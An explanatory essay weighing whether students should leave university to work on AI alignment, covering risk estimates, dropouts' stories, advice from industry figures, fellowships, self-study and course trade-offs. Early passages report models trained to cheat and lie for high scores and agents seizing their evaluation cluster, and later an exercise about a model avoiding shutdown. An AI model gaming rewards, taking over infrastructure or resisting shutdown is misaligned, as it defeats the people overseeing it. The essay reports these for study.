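# Whether to leave university early to work on AI alignment

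## The choice and the students who have faced it

Some university students leave before they graduate, or consider it, because they expect advanced AI to arrive within years and want to help make it safe. Most have alignment research in mind, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and on detecting when they do not. Alignment research is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and field-building, such as running student groups and courses to bring people into the field and support them. The phrase "leaving for alignment" is therefore used loosely. For example, one of the two best-known students to leave became a technical writer.

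The problem that alignment researchers work on starts with how developers train AI. One technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, made ChatGPT possible. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want. If a bad answer can score well, such as a confident report of work that never happened, training makes the model more likely to give it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique and now leads the Alignment Research Center, thinks this is already going wrong. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which he argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people for high scores, and that penalties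 for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. He thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

Existential risk is the chance of an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Entrepreneur's *The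 Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*. These are personal judgements, and averaging them would be misleading because they cover different risks: a takeover if developers take few precautions, extinction within a decade, and a bad outcome of an unstated kind.

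Some informed people reject the whole picture. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and persistent critic of the industry, said in August 2025 that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely, that talk to the contrary was marketing, and that extinction was far-fetched. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ.) Marketing does not easily explain why Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry altogether over the same fear. His departure is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is correct.

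A student could accept Christiano's coin flip and still have no reason to leave university, because the size of a danger does not determine what one person should do about it. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left, told Forbes she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (quoted in Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). That concern alone is a reason to stop working towards a degree, but it would support leaving to travel just as well as leaving to work on alignment. It becomes a reason to do alignment work only if one more person, starting sooner, can change the outcome.

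Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different argument, that if AI automates your career by the end of the decade, every year in college shortens an already short career. This argument doesn't depend on extinction, but it does assume that a year in college produces little. Jurković's own years are a counterexample, because while enrolled he did AI safety research under graduate students, worked part-time in the field, and did field-building.

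### What leaving early can mean

"Dropping out" covers arrangements that differ mostly in how hard they are to undo. Permanent withdrawal ends the student's enrolment, with no agreed way to return. A leave of absence is a university-approved pause, after which the student may return under the university's rules. The two can look identical for the first few months, since the student moves to the same city and starts the same job either way, but the difference becomes clear when the job ends or turns out badly.

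Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and the most famous dropout in this debate, left Stanford in 2005 after two years to co-found Loopt, an app for sharing one's location with friends. According to Fortune (2025), he has since played the decision down, saying that he could always have returned if things had not worked out. His example therefore does not support leaving university without a way back.

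Two milder options let a student keep working toward the degree. One is to stay enrolled but move hours from coursework to alignment, as Jurković did. He ruled out majoring in computer science or statistics because the required courses would take too much time, and instead designed his own major through a Harvard department that permits it. He also avoided time-consuming courses unless they were obviously useful. He estimates that the custom major alone freed hundreds of hours for AI safety, but he also thinks he overcorrected a little and wishes he had taken more advanced statistics.

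A student can graduate early by packing the remaining requirements into fewer terms. They get the degree sooner but have less time for research during those terms. This suits someone who has already earned most of the credits, but it offers little to a first-year student who wants to start alignment work now.

Students can't always choose freely among these forms. Jurković, an international student, needed a bachelor's degree to stay and work in the United States, so he took a lighter load instead of leaving. He thinks that without this constraint he would probably have left by his third year to work or study full-time in AI safety.

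### How many have left

In what seems to be the only published count, Jurković put the number of students in Boston who had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI at only around 10 over three years. He gave no method, so he was presumably counting people he knew or had heard of, and he may have missed some who left quietly. The figure also includes leaves of absence, so at most about 10 of the students he counted left permanently.

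He compared that number with the more than 100 Boston students who were considering work on AI safety. The ratio is about one in ten, but the 10 departures accumulated over three years and the 100 students were counted at a single point in time, so the true share of interested students who leave is probably lower. Harvard and MIT together teach more than 10,000 undergraduates, and three or so departures a year would be about 0.03% of them.

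Jurković said that the number had been rising slowly, and he expected many more departures over the next few years. That may have happened. Much advice about leaving appeared in 2026, and AI researchers made several frightening public statements, but no one appears to have updated the Boston count or made one for another city.

The press coverage gives a different impression. In August 2025 Victoria Feng reported in Forbes on students at Harvard and MIT who were dropping out for fear of superintelligent AI. *No Fate But What We Make*, an unsigned post on the blog elmerdata.ai, called this a "rare dropout wave", and Hooper, a blogger at the Times of Israel, wrote of an "exodus". Both posts and Landymore's piece rely on the Forbes article, so all four rest on one piece of reporting, for which Feng interviewed a handful of recent dropouts and graduates.

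Two of those dropouts, Blair and Adam Kaufman, recur in the retellings. Blair had hoped to meet other people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. She now writes for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to go back. Kaufman left Harvard, where he studied physics and computer science, to work full time on deceptive behaviour in AI systems at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. When sharing the Forbes article, a friend of the students interviewed pointed out that both had found work at established organisations in the field, and did not endorse dropping out for anyone who lacked a good opportunity and a great deal of resilience.

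Their cases show that leaving university early can lead to work on AI safety, but not how often it does. A journalist looking for students who left to do this work will find the ones who are doing it. Someone who left, studied alone for a year, was repeatedly rejected and went home would be hard to find and would make a worse story. Nobody has published a follow-up of everyone who left.

Far more students worry about AI than leave university over it. Researchers for Gallup and the Lumina Foundation interviewed 3,800 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025, and Good Times' *AI and Career Choices* reports that about 16% had changed their major because they feared AI would undermine their intended career, while as many as 47% had considered it. These students were mostly worried about jobs. The evidence for existential worry is weaker, but elmerdata.ai mentions surveys in which half of Harvard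 undergraduates considered the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. If that is roughly right, thousands of Harvard students share the belief that motivated Blair and Kaufman, and almost all of them are still enrolled.

### Who advises what

The most direct call to leave comes from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI and one of the main developers of its o1 reasoning model. In a podcast interview in November 2026, he advised promising students to quit university and join the AI labs now, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He has hired people who did so and rates them highly. Brown has a doctorate, and his employer wants to recruit the students he was advising. He was also talking about AI companies in general, where most jobs are not in alignment. A student who fears what these companies are building could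 follow his advice and spend the next two years speeding up that work.

Altman's advice is softer and has more to do with founding companies. In August 2026 he told an audience of technology interns that two years at Stanford had been "the exact right amount of time" for him, that staying longer would have brought sharply diminishing returns, and that college perhaps should not last as long as it does. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026) also reports his concession that college had been a great place to meet people, live on his own and work on projects. He acknowledged too that "you don't get to run the experiment twice", which is why one career can prove little.

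Altman has been making similar remarks for years. Fortune (2024) reported that he warned high school students that too much stability is itself a risk, then joked that they should not go home and tell their parents he had told them to drop out. At a later OpenAI conference, he said he envied 20-year-old dropouts because there is so much for them to build. He told the interns that one person in a room can now make a whole startup with little more than a lot of AI tokens, which OpenAI sells.

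Money is another reason to leave. The investor Peter Thiel, a mentor of Altman's, gives people under 22 a total of $250,000 over two years to leave university, according to the Russian-language article *Сэм Альтман советует студентам учиться 2 года вместо 4* (2026). That sum covers a founder's living costs for two years, and the founder could also make a lot of money if the company succeeds. Neither Thiel's offer nor Altman's story is much of a guide for a student who would be leaving for a nonprofit salary or unpaid study.

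Paul Graham disagrees with Altman about leaving college for a startup. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed Loopt and that Altman later ran. He has advised students against leaving because they will have other chances to join or found startups but cannot get their college years back. His advice deserves some extra weight because it goes against the interest of a firm that invests in young founders. However, it does not apply neatly to alignment, because a student who expects AGI in a few years rejects the premise that better chances will come later.

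In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*, Krishnamurthi (2026), who teaches computer science at Brown University, tells new students that the purpose of college is to come out mentally as close to middle-aged as possible. He means that they should gain depth through long practice, until they can sense when an argument has a hole or a result is too good to be true. He argues that people with this depth get a great deal out of AI tools, while people without it fail without noticing. He has an obvious stake in universities and says openly that they need to justify themselves. Depth matters in alignment research, where a wrong result may look like good news about a model's safety, but whether a student needs a university to acquire it is a separate question.

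A doctoral student in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, gave a stricter warning. Replying to a student who feared for the job market in computer science, the doctoral student strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out, except people with an excellent alternative, and suggested that a degree may become a stronger signal as AI makes it harder to tell applicants apart by test tasks.

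Jurković's own rule is to leave for a definite position and otherwise stay and keep applying, which is close to that exception. He works in AI safety and wants more people in it, which might bias him in favour of leaving, though he did not give up his own degree.

These people disagree less than their headlines suggest. Brown's evidence comes from people he had hired, so they already had jobs to go to. Altman left for a company and could still return to Stanford. The doctoral student would accept someone leaving for an excellent offer, and Jurković would welcome it. They disagree about how good an offer has to be and what to tell the much larger number of students who have none. The advice about startups and AI companies is least useful for students without offers, because a would-be alignment researcher usually needs one and a would-be founder doesn't.

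### The questions that decide the matter

The comparison depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. A student who leaves usually gives up more than a degree. The alternative may be a degree with research on the side, as it was for Jurković, so leaving is harder to justify than a contrast between "alignment" and "homework" suggests. Six questions help compare staying with leaving.

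1. What would the student leave for? It could be a job, a research fellowship (a funded programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do a project under a mentor), or upskilling, the field's word for study aimed at becoming employable in AI safety.
2. What can the student learn outside a degree, and what does the degree teach that is hard to pick up elsewhere?
3. What does a finished degree secure in earnings, jobs and visas? Some of this is a credential effect, meaning that it comes from holding the certificate and not from what the student learned.
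4. How long is the student's working horizon, the number of years during which their own work can still affect how advanced AI turns out? The answer depends on their timeline, which is their forecast of when AGI or something comparable will arrive. Jurković's median went from 20 years to 3 in the course of one degree, and then back up to 5.
5. Would an earlier start reduce existential risk? That is a question about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the student acts and what would have happened otherwise, and so also about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work.
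6. How much of the plan can the student test before giving up the place at university, and on what terms could they come back?

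## The jobs and programmes a student could leave for

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, thinks that students considering dropping out should compare staying at university with specific alternatives, such as jobs at particular organisations. Students usually frame the choice as school or no school, which he considers a mistake because "don't go to school" isn't a plan, just as "don't go into finance" isn't a career plan.

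Students can misjudge the choice between staying and leaving because only staying is easy to imagine. A student knows what next term looks like, down to the boring lectures, while life after leaving could be anything. A stranger online bluntly warned one student who was thinking of leaving that their reasons for leaving were general and long-term, while their reasons against were specific things they would have to do, and that this would lead to a painful realization when the time came to act.

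*Arguments for and against me dropping out* is an essay by a student who had begun to put AI safety organising ahead of coursework. The student also admits to having no clear, concrete plan beyond "generalist" work in the near future. The essay is better than most on what staying would involve. The student estimates their engagement with classes at about 65% in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expects about 15% in the next. Staying would therefore realistically mean a degree that gets little of their attention, which is not the education people usually have in mind when they defend staying.

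That is the right baseline, but it weakens the case for leaving. Someone who gives coursework a tenth of their effort already has the rest for AI safety, so leaving would free little time. It would save tuition fees and let the student move to another city. If those are the real gains, the student should weigh them directly.

One of Xu's readers objected that few students can choose between school and a job at a named organisation. The reader said the usual alternative to school is a period of working out what to do with one's life, probably with some trial work and a lot of reading. The reader thought this period was valuable in itself, because many people who leave school are directing their own attention for the first time. On this view, someone who considers only ready-made offers would miss most of the benefit.

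The objection is a fair reason to add an entry to Xu's list. A student can write down "six months of exploration" and say what they will read, which organisations they will approach and who will pay the rent. That plan has to be better than exploring over a summer or during a leave of absence. Another reader pointed out that "staying" can also mean transferring to a university abroad or taking a gap year.

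Jurković's rule is to leave only for a definite position, so he asks friends who are thinking of dropping out, "Drop out to do what?" If the answer is to study alone and look for a job, he hesitates, because he considers school "a great waiting room", where a student can keep learning and applying without a gap in their CV. How long it makes sense to wait depends on the job or programme the student wants.

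### A post at a safety organisation

Blair and Kaufman both found work at established organisations without a degree, so at least two employers in the field do not insist on one. A full-time job is the easiest option to compare with staying at university, because someone who knows the work has judged the student able to do it, and the student knows the pay before leaving. The offer is weaker evidence of how long the work will last. Many safety organisations depend on grants, so a student should ask how many months of funding the employer has and whether the post is permanent.

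Students can do much of what leads to such a post while still enrolled, as Jurković did. He gives a lot of credit to his friends, who helped one another stay on track and get the positions they wanted. He counts the ten seconds he spent messaging a friend to apply to MATS, one of the main research fellowships, among the most useful of his life.

Students can find an unusual number of such friends in Boston. Jurković suspects that at most universities hardly anyone takes AGI seriously, as was true of Harvard when he arrived. A student at one of those universities gives up less by leaving, and might gain from moving to a city where safety organisations have their offices. But a summer internship or a transfer might achieve the same thing without dropping out.

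### AI companies and what they ask for

OpenAI's residency is a six-month paid programme for people who want to enter AI research from neighbouring fields such as physics or neuroscience. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported that the company claimed to set no formal education or work requirements. It did require the same standard of mathematics and programming as it expects of full-time staff. Jackie Hehir, who managed the residency, said applicants did not need a degree in advanced mathematics but had to be very comfortable with the concepts.

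In July 2025, residents earned $210,000 a year pro rata, or about $105,000 for the six months, and OpenAI paid them to move to San Francisco. Nearly every resident who performed well received a full-time offer, and everyone who had received one so far had accepted, but it is unclear how many residents performed well. OpenAI also took only about 30 people a year. The residency was for AI research in general, so a resident might end up working on something far from alignment, and a job at such a company may not reduce existential risk at all. Because the work was full-time, an enrolled student would probably have needed a leave of absence.

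OpenAI has employed people without degrees. Znews' *Thử thách kỳ quái Sam Altman đặt ra khi tuyển dụng*, a Vietnamese news article, names Will DePue, a researcher on the video generator Sora who had only a high-school diploma, and Chris Olah, a former OpenAI employee with no formal training. Others had only a bachelor's degree, including Aditya Ramesh, who created the image generator DALL-E. VietNamNet's *Bỏ học THPT, chàng trai tự học AI trình độ tiến sĩ* describes Gabriel Petersson, who left secondary school in Sweden in 2019 to join a small startup and later got a job on the Sora team.

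Olah is the most relevant of these people to a student interested in alignment. He later co-founded Anthropic and helped pioneer interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. DePue and Petersson worked on generating video.

All three had something better than a degree to show. DePue started learning to program at 17 and had published research at OpenAI by 21. Petersson had built recommendation systems at his startup and then worked as a software engineer at two more companies, including the image-generation company Midjourney. He says companies want to make money and will hire anyone who shows they can create value. That may well be true for product teams, where a candidate can show a working program. An alignment result is harder to check, so a newcomer may depend more on an experienced researcher who can vouch for it.

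No AI company seems to have published a count of its staff without degrees, so it is hard to say how common such hires are. Business Insider's *New ranking* of the universities that OpenAI's employees attended puts Stanford far ahead, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The data come from online profiles and cover only part of the workforce. The ranking shows that OpenAI draws heavily on a few elite universities, but it does not separate graduates from people who left early, so someone who quit Stanford after three years would presumably still count towards Stanford's total.

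If admission to a famous university already impresses recruiters, leaving before graduation may do little harm to a student's chances with them. A student at a less famous university may have a greater need for the degree, or for published work to replace it. Some job adverts ask for a degree "or equivalent experience", which helps candidates with several years of relevant work, but a second-year student rarely has that. Government employers and visa rules can be much less flexible.

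### Noam Brown's hires

Brown bases his advice to students partly on people he has hired. He gave the advice, which he called his most controversial opinion, on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*. According to Radar Digital, he said that he had hired people who left before completing the final year of their undergraduate degree, and that they had performed exceptionally.

They probably did, but Brown knows them because OpenAI chose them for their ability, and he never worked with the students who left hoping for such a job and didn't get one. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 promising students leave university to join AI companies, that the companies hire ten of them, and that nine of the ten do superbly. Brown would see nine successes in ten hires, but a student deciding whether to leave, knowing only that they resemble the 200, would have a 4.5% chance of the same success.

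If OpenAI recruited Brown's hires while they were still enrolled, they followed Jurković's rule, and their success supports leaving for a definite job. If they left first and applied afterwards, their success is almost no guide to the odds, because the sample excludes people who left and were not hired.

People who leave before finishing their final year have already had about three years of university, so their performance isn't evidence for leaving after one. Brown also doesn't compare them with similar people he hired after graduation. Someone who does exceptional work at 21 would probably have done exceptional work at 22. If so, leaving early gained them one year at OpenAI, and whether it was worthwhile depends on the value of that year.

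Brown thinks it was worth a lot because he expects AI systems to help develop their successors and progress to stay rapid over the next two years, although he named limited computing power and dependence on human experts as obstacles. When the interviewer pointed out that he had not dropped out himself, he replied that he had studied before the current boom. His answer is consistent, and a student who shares his forecast has good reason to hurry, but the forecast does not make any company more likely to hire that student.

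### Research fellowships

A fellowship is the most natural first step for students who can do supervised research but don't yet have enough experience for a permanent job. MATS is a fellowship that lasts about three months. Astra, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, is similar. Both reject most applicants.

Jurković treats a place at MATS or Astra as just as good a reason to leave as a full-time role. That seems too generous if leaving means withdrawing permanently, because a fellowship ends after a few months and the fellow then has to find a job or another grant. A leave of absence fits the length of a fellowship much better. A summer programme that accepts enrolled students may not require any leave.

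The low chance of success in any one round is a reason to apply early and often, which students can do without leaving university. If each application had a 5% chance (again a made-up figure) and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one place from ten applications would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty applications, it would be about 64%.

The true figures are probably lower, because every application comes from the same person with the same CV. In an extreme case, one applicant in ten might have a 50% chance at every programme and the other nine no chance at all. The average chance per application would still be 5%, but a student who didn't know which group they were in would have only about a 10% chance of getting a place in ten attempts. Most applicants presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Sending more applications therefore helps less than the simple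 formula implies, and becoming a better researcher between rounds helps more, so waiting is most useful to students who spend the time doing research.

Former fellows' careers should be read with the same caution as Brown's hires, since mentors pick the applicants who already look most likely to succeed. Suppose 40 of a programme's 50 fellows work in AI safety two years later. That 80% figure doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field anyway. If 30 would have, the programme is responsible for ten of those careers, or a fifth of its intake, rather than all 40.

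Whatever its cause, that 80% would still be a rough guide to the prospects of a student who already has a place. It would be a better guide if the programme reported its undergraduates separately, because a cohort may also include people with doctorates or years of engineering work. Measuring what the programme itself adds would require following the applicants who narrowly missed a place and seeing how many entered the field without it.

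### Field-building and founding an organisation

Leaving university to do campus field-building is awkward, because much of the work depends on being a student. Organisers meet people in classes and halls of residence, and new students arrive every year. Boston's student AI safety community developed while Jurković was at Harvard. He considers it arguably the most successful in the world and attributes its success to a strong group of friends.

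A Canadian computer science graduate joined their university's AI club hoping to turn its attention to alignment, but found that most members had already decided that machine learning was a career skill and not a threat. The graduate now considers the effort mostly a mistake. A student should probably try field-building on their own campus before giving up a degree for it. If they then consider a paid job at an organisation that runs courses or supports student groups, they should ask the same questions about funding and permanence as they would about any other job.

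Founding an organisation gets the best publicity of these options. VietNamNet reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called this the best time in a decade for dropouts and recent graduates to start companies. The firm makes its money by investing in startups, so it gains when more people found them, even if most fail. The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, points out that leaving university has become increasingly normal but succeeding afterwards remains rare. The familiar stories about Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg obscure this difference.

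Even Altman left Stanford to pursue an opportunity he already had, which Fortune calls "unexpected", rather than to look for an idea.

Founding a safety organisation also differs from founding an app company. Many safety organisations have no product to sell and depend on donors, who have to judge whether the founders understand the problem and can do the work. A student with no research record and few contacts in the field will find it hard to convince them. A student who has already run a successful project, and has a funder willing to pay for its next year, has a real alternative to staying at university.

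### Independent study

That leaves the student who has no offer and plans to study alone, on savings or a grant, until an employer notices them. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes how this can go wrong. Its author spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. He started in a stronger position than most dropouts because he already had a bachelor's degree in computer science with very good grades.

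In 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University, where he ran experiments on interrupting AI systems that learn from rewards. He also spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would persuade BERI, a nonprofit, to hire him. Ought, a research organisation, turned down his application, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

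Then Paul Christiano agreed to fund him, for a total of nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The researcher had decided he needed $5,000 a month, which would come to $45,000 in total. He remarks that this sounds like a lot to a student and not much to a software developer, and he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without income out of it. When the money ended, he applied to two funds, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams work on research projects, accepted him for spring 2020 and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he could not find the money to support himself during it. Students would do well to check what a programme pays before deciding to leave university for it.

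He blames himself for most of this. His results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and he had not built relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. He lived far from the main research centres, missed the best events, and did not want to move for family reasons. He also wasted time and didn't get that under control until the start of 2020, which was too late. Above all, he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field, and months of self-study did not close the gap.

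In later notes, he changed his mind about what he should have done instead. Two weeks after publishing the essay, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning. He thought he would have made faster progress once he had funding if he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. In December 2020, he wrote that projects might have been fine, as long as he had stayed in one area and not started from scratch each time. He thought he might even have done better in programming-language theory, which already interested him, than in machine learning, which seemed more relevant.

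One failure isn't enough to tell which diagnosis is right, but under either one, he needed someone to tell him much earlier that he was on the wrong track. He writes that research always left him doubting whether his work was useful, while with software he knew whether it worked. He thought more feedback would help, but getting it would have taken still more time and better relationships. Someone studying alone has to seek out the feedback that a university supervisor or fellowship mentor gives as part of the arrangement.

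The account is from 2020, and a student today would have more programmes to apply to and AI tools to learn with. Someone free to move to Berkeley or London would also avoid one of his main problems. But he had a degree and professional software experience to fall back on, and when he stopped he planned to look for a job or contracts in software. A student who left university to do the same thing would lack the degree and probably the experience.

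For the same reason, one of Xu's readers advised programmers and students differently. The reader argued that programmers who want to quit their jobs to learn about AI safety should do so, because they have an excellent safety net. But the reader thought many students should stay in university if no organisation would hire them yet, they have shown few signs of exceptional ability, and they neither dislike school nor want to found anything. The reader gave this advice more strongly to students drawn to theory or academic work.

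A student who finishes the degree can still face this stage. The Canadian graduate now lives on savings, applies to fellowships and tries to keep a public study journal, as a dropout might, and worries that some of the time spent on the degree would have been better spent on alignment. The degree makes it easier to find other work if the applications fail, but it did not lead to an offer in alignment, so a student who stays needs to be working towards one before the final year ends.

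## Learning alignment research inside and outside a degree

The researcher who gave up on alignment in 2020 never decided whether he should have started with the basics of machine learning or with projects. A student deciding whether to leave university faces a similar question, since courses mostly cover the basics and people in research jobs learn mostly through projects. The right mix depends on the role the student wants.

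### What the work requires

One beginner's exercise uses most of the skills at once. Neel Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, asks newcomers to make a small language model more cheerful. (Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows.) The student gets another model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and runs them all through the small model. Halfway through its layers, the small model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, or vector. The student averages the vectors for the happy prompts, averages those for the sad prompts, and subtracts:

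v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

The student then adds v to the small model's internal numbers while it writes, and has another model rate how happy the replies sound. If the method works, the ratings go up.

The student needs programming, usually in Python, to extract those numbers, and linear algebra to understand why the subtraction might isolate happiness. The ratings could also rise for an unrelated reason, so the student needs enough experimental design to try a random vector of the same length as a control, and enough statistics to judge whether the rise is bigger than the ordinary variation between replies. The student then has to write up the result so that a stranger can check it.

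The exercise doesn't teach anyone to judge which questions are worth asking, a skill researchers call research taste. Nanda thinks beginners should mostly ignore it at first, because it develops slowly and they can get a question from a mentor or a published paper in the meantime.

Experimental design matters a great deal in alignment because a misaligned model and an incompetent one can behave the same way. ARENA, a London bootcamp that publishes its exercises free online, has a set about a model that took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. According to *New ARENA material* (2026), students learn to test whether such behaviour is misaligned or has a more benign explanation, such as the model "just being really dumb".

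The skills needed vary by role. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, separates empirical work (experiments on existing models) from theoretical work (mathematics and careful reasoning about future models). People who carry out empirical research need to be very good programmers. Research leads, who propose projects and run teams, program less but need better research taste and a stronger grasp of theory, and the vast majority have a PhD. Theorists spend much of their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks, and there are fewer jobs for them.

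The guide also gives tests a student could try while still enrolled. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic set the bar at being able to add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. The Alignment Research Center was open to theorists with no research background, and looked for creativity and experience proving theorems, among other things. But parts of the guide date from 2022 and 2023, and coding agents (AI systems that write and edit programs) have since made the two programming tests easier to pass without the skill they were meant to measure.

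A student who turns out to be a mediocre researcher still has options. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* looked at three years of adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board and found that employers often wanted research skills together with others, such as software engineering, information security, management or policy. Research skills mattered little for leadership posts. Benjamin Todd, in a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, said that people without an AI background can move into policy or communications in a couple of months, though he conceded that many jobs in the field are very competitive. He advises asking people at a chosen organisation what they would do if they had three months to become the best possible candidate for a particular job. A student could also use their answers to decide which remaining courses are worth taking.

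### Courses, mentors and studying alone

A degree in mathematics, computer science or engineering usually covers the calculus, linear algebra and probability that machine learning relies on. 80,000 Hours recommends such a degree, but ranks mathematics well below programming and practical machine learning. It also points out that, in self-study, the exercises in a textbook or online course are more valuable than the explanations. Anyone can get the exercises without enrolling, but a university adds deadlines and someone to mark the work and explain what went wrong.

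Universities now offer courses in AI safety, although the same guide says there probably aren't any yet. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course for 2026–27 that includes decision theory and mathematical models of goal-directed behaviour. The final project determines the grade, there are no formal prerequisites, and outsiders may sit in if space allows. Its reading list points to lecture notes from similar courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard, so a student at one of those universities may be able to study alignment for credit.

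Student groups offer lighter options, such as MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with experienced facilitators and no work outside the weekly meeting. This is enough for participants to learn the main arguments, but not to learn how to run an experiment.

ARENA's online curriculum is the obvious place to start. Its first four chapters cover the fundamentals of deep learning, interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models, and contain 28 sets of exercises, according to *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), a post on Classmethod's developer blog. A fifth chapter, on alignment science, opened in 2026 with five more sets, each of which takes one to two days. If the older sets take about as long, all 33 would take roughly 260 to 530 hours at eight hours a day, or seven to thirteen weeks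 of full-time study. Few people need the whole curriculum. The main prerequisite for the new sets is building a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) from scratch.

ARENA published its materials because it received far more applications than it had places. Participants work through the same exercises, but with company and supervision. ARENA (2025) planned to take around 30 people for four to five weeks in January and February 2026. They would program in pairs, replicate a published paper with help from teaching assistants, and finish with a week-long research project under a mentor. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend. It expects people to attend everything except an optional first week, so the programme could clash with the start of a spring term.

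Someone working through the exercises at home gets feedback from automatic tests, which show whether a function returns the right answer. The tests can't show whether the student understands why the answer is right, or whether an experiment they design later is worth running. 80,000 Hours warns that learning independently is fairly tough for many people because it offers much less structure and mentorship. It suggests getting feedback on the choice of papers before spending more than about 100 hours reproducing them.

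Nanda has the most detailed plan for getting from exercises to research. He allows at most a month for the basics. The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, taking at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. After that, the newcomer works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops each project at the end of its sprint unless it looks very promising. The plan starts with the skills that get the fastest feedback. A beginner finds out within minutes whether a plot makes sense, but may need months to find out whether a research question was a good one.

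A mentor speeds up the slow part of learning to do research. When Nanda began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in could make. He reports that fellows entirely new to interpretability often publish at a top conference within a few months, though these fellows were already strong enough to get a place. He also warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor research taste. A badly supervised project could easily teach less than a good lecture course, and a student can only partly check a mentor's quality in advance, by talking to people the mentor has supervised.

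### A semester's hours, spent two ways

A demanding statistics course might take 12 hours a week for 14 weeks, or 168 hours. (All the hours in this comparison are illustrative.) The student spends 42 hours in lectures, 96 on twelve problem sets and 30 revising for the exam. They get the problem sets back marked, and a grade for the course. By the end they should know when the assumptions behind a standard test fail, and how many samples an experiment needs for its result to be meaningful. The course doesn't require them to choose a research question, and every problem it sets has a known answer.

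The same 168 hours would make 21 eight-hour days of supervised research. A complete beginner could spend nearly all of that time on Nanda's first month of basics. A student who already has the basics could fit in three three-day projects (72 hours), a two-week sprint (80 hours) and 16 hours of writing, with a supervisor's comments every week. The sprint would quite likely end in a negative result. The student would still have a piece of written work, someone who could vouch for them, and a much better idea of whether they like research. But they would learn only the statistics the project needed, and they might learn those incorrectly if the supervisor was also weak in statistics.

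A two-week full-time sprint takes nearly seven weeks at 12 hours a week. Research suffers from this more than coursework does, because coursework is already divided into weekly assignments. It may therefore make sense to take courses during term and save research for the summer. But waiting would be hard to justify for a student who has never tried research, because doing a project would help them judge whether leaving university is a good idea.

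Jurković made this choice repeatedly over four years. He reasoned that students normally take a broad range of hard courses because they expect a 40-year career, which gives them decades to use the knowledge. For someone who expects less than a decade of useful work, each hard course takes up whole percentage points of their remaining productive time.

His arithmetic holds up. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 168-hour course takes 0.2% of a 40-year career and 1.7% of a five-year one. But the same figures show how little a course has to achieve to be worthwhile. If T is the working horizon in years and c is the hours the course takes, the course repays its time when it makes the remaining work better by more than

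c / (2,000T − c)

For the 168-hour course, that is about 1.7% when T is five years and 4.4% when T is two. An empirical researcher who draws conclusions from noisy data every week could plausibly gain that much from a statistics course, but probably not from one in operating systems. The formula only compares the course with starting work straight away. If a research project in the same hours would improve the student's later work by 6%, the course has to improve it by more than that.

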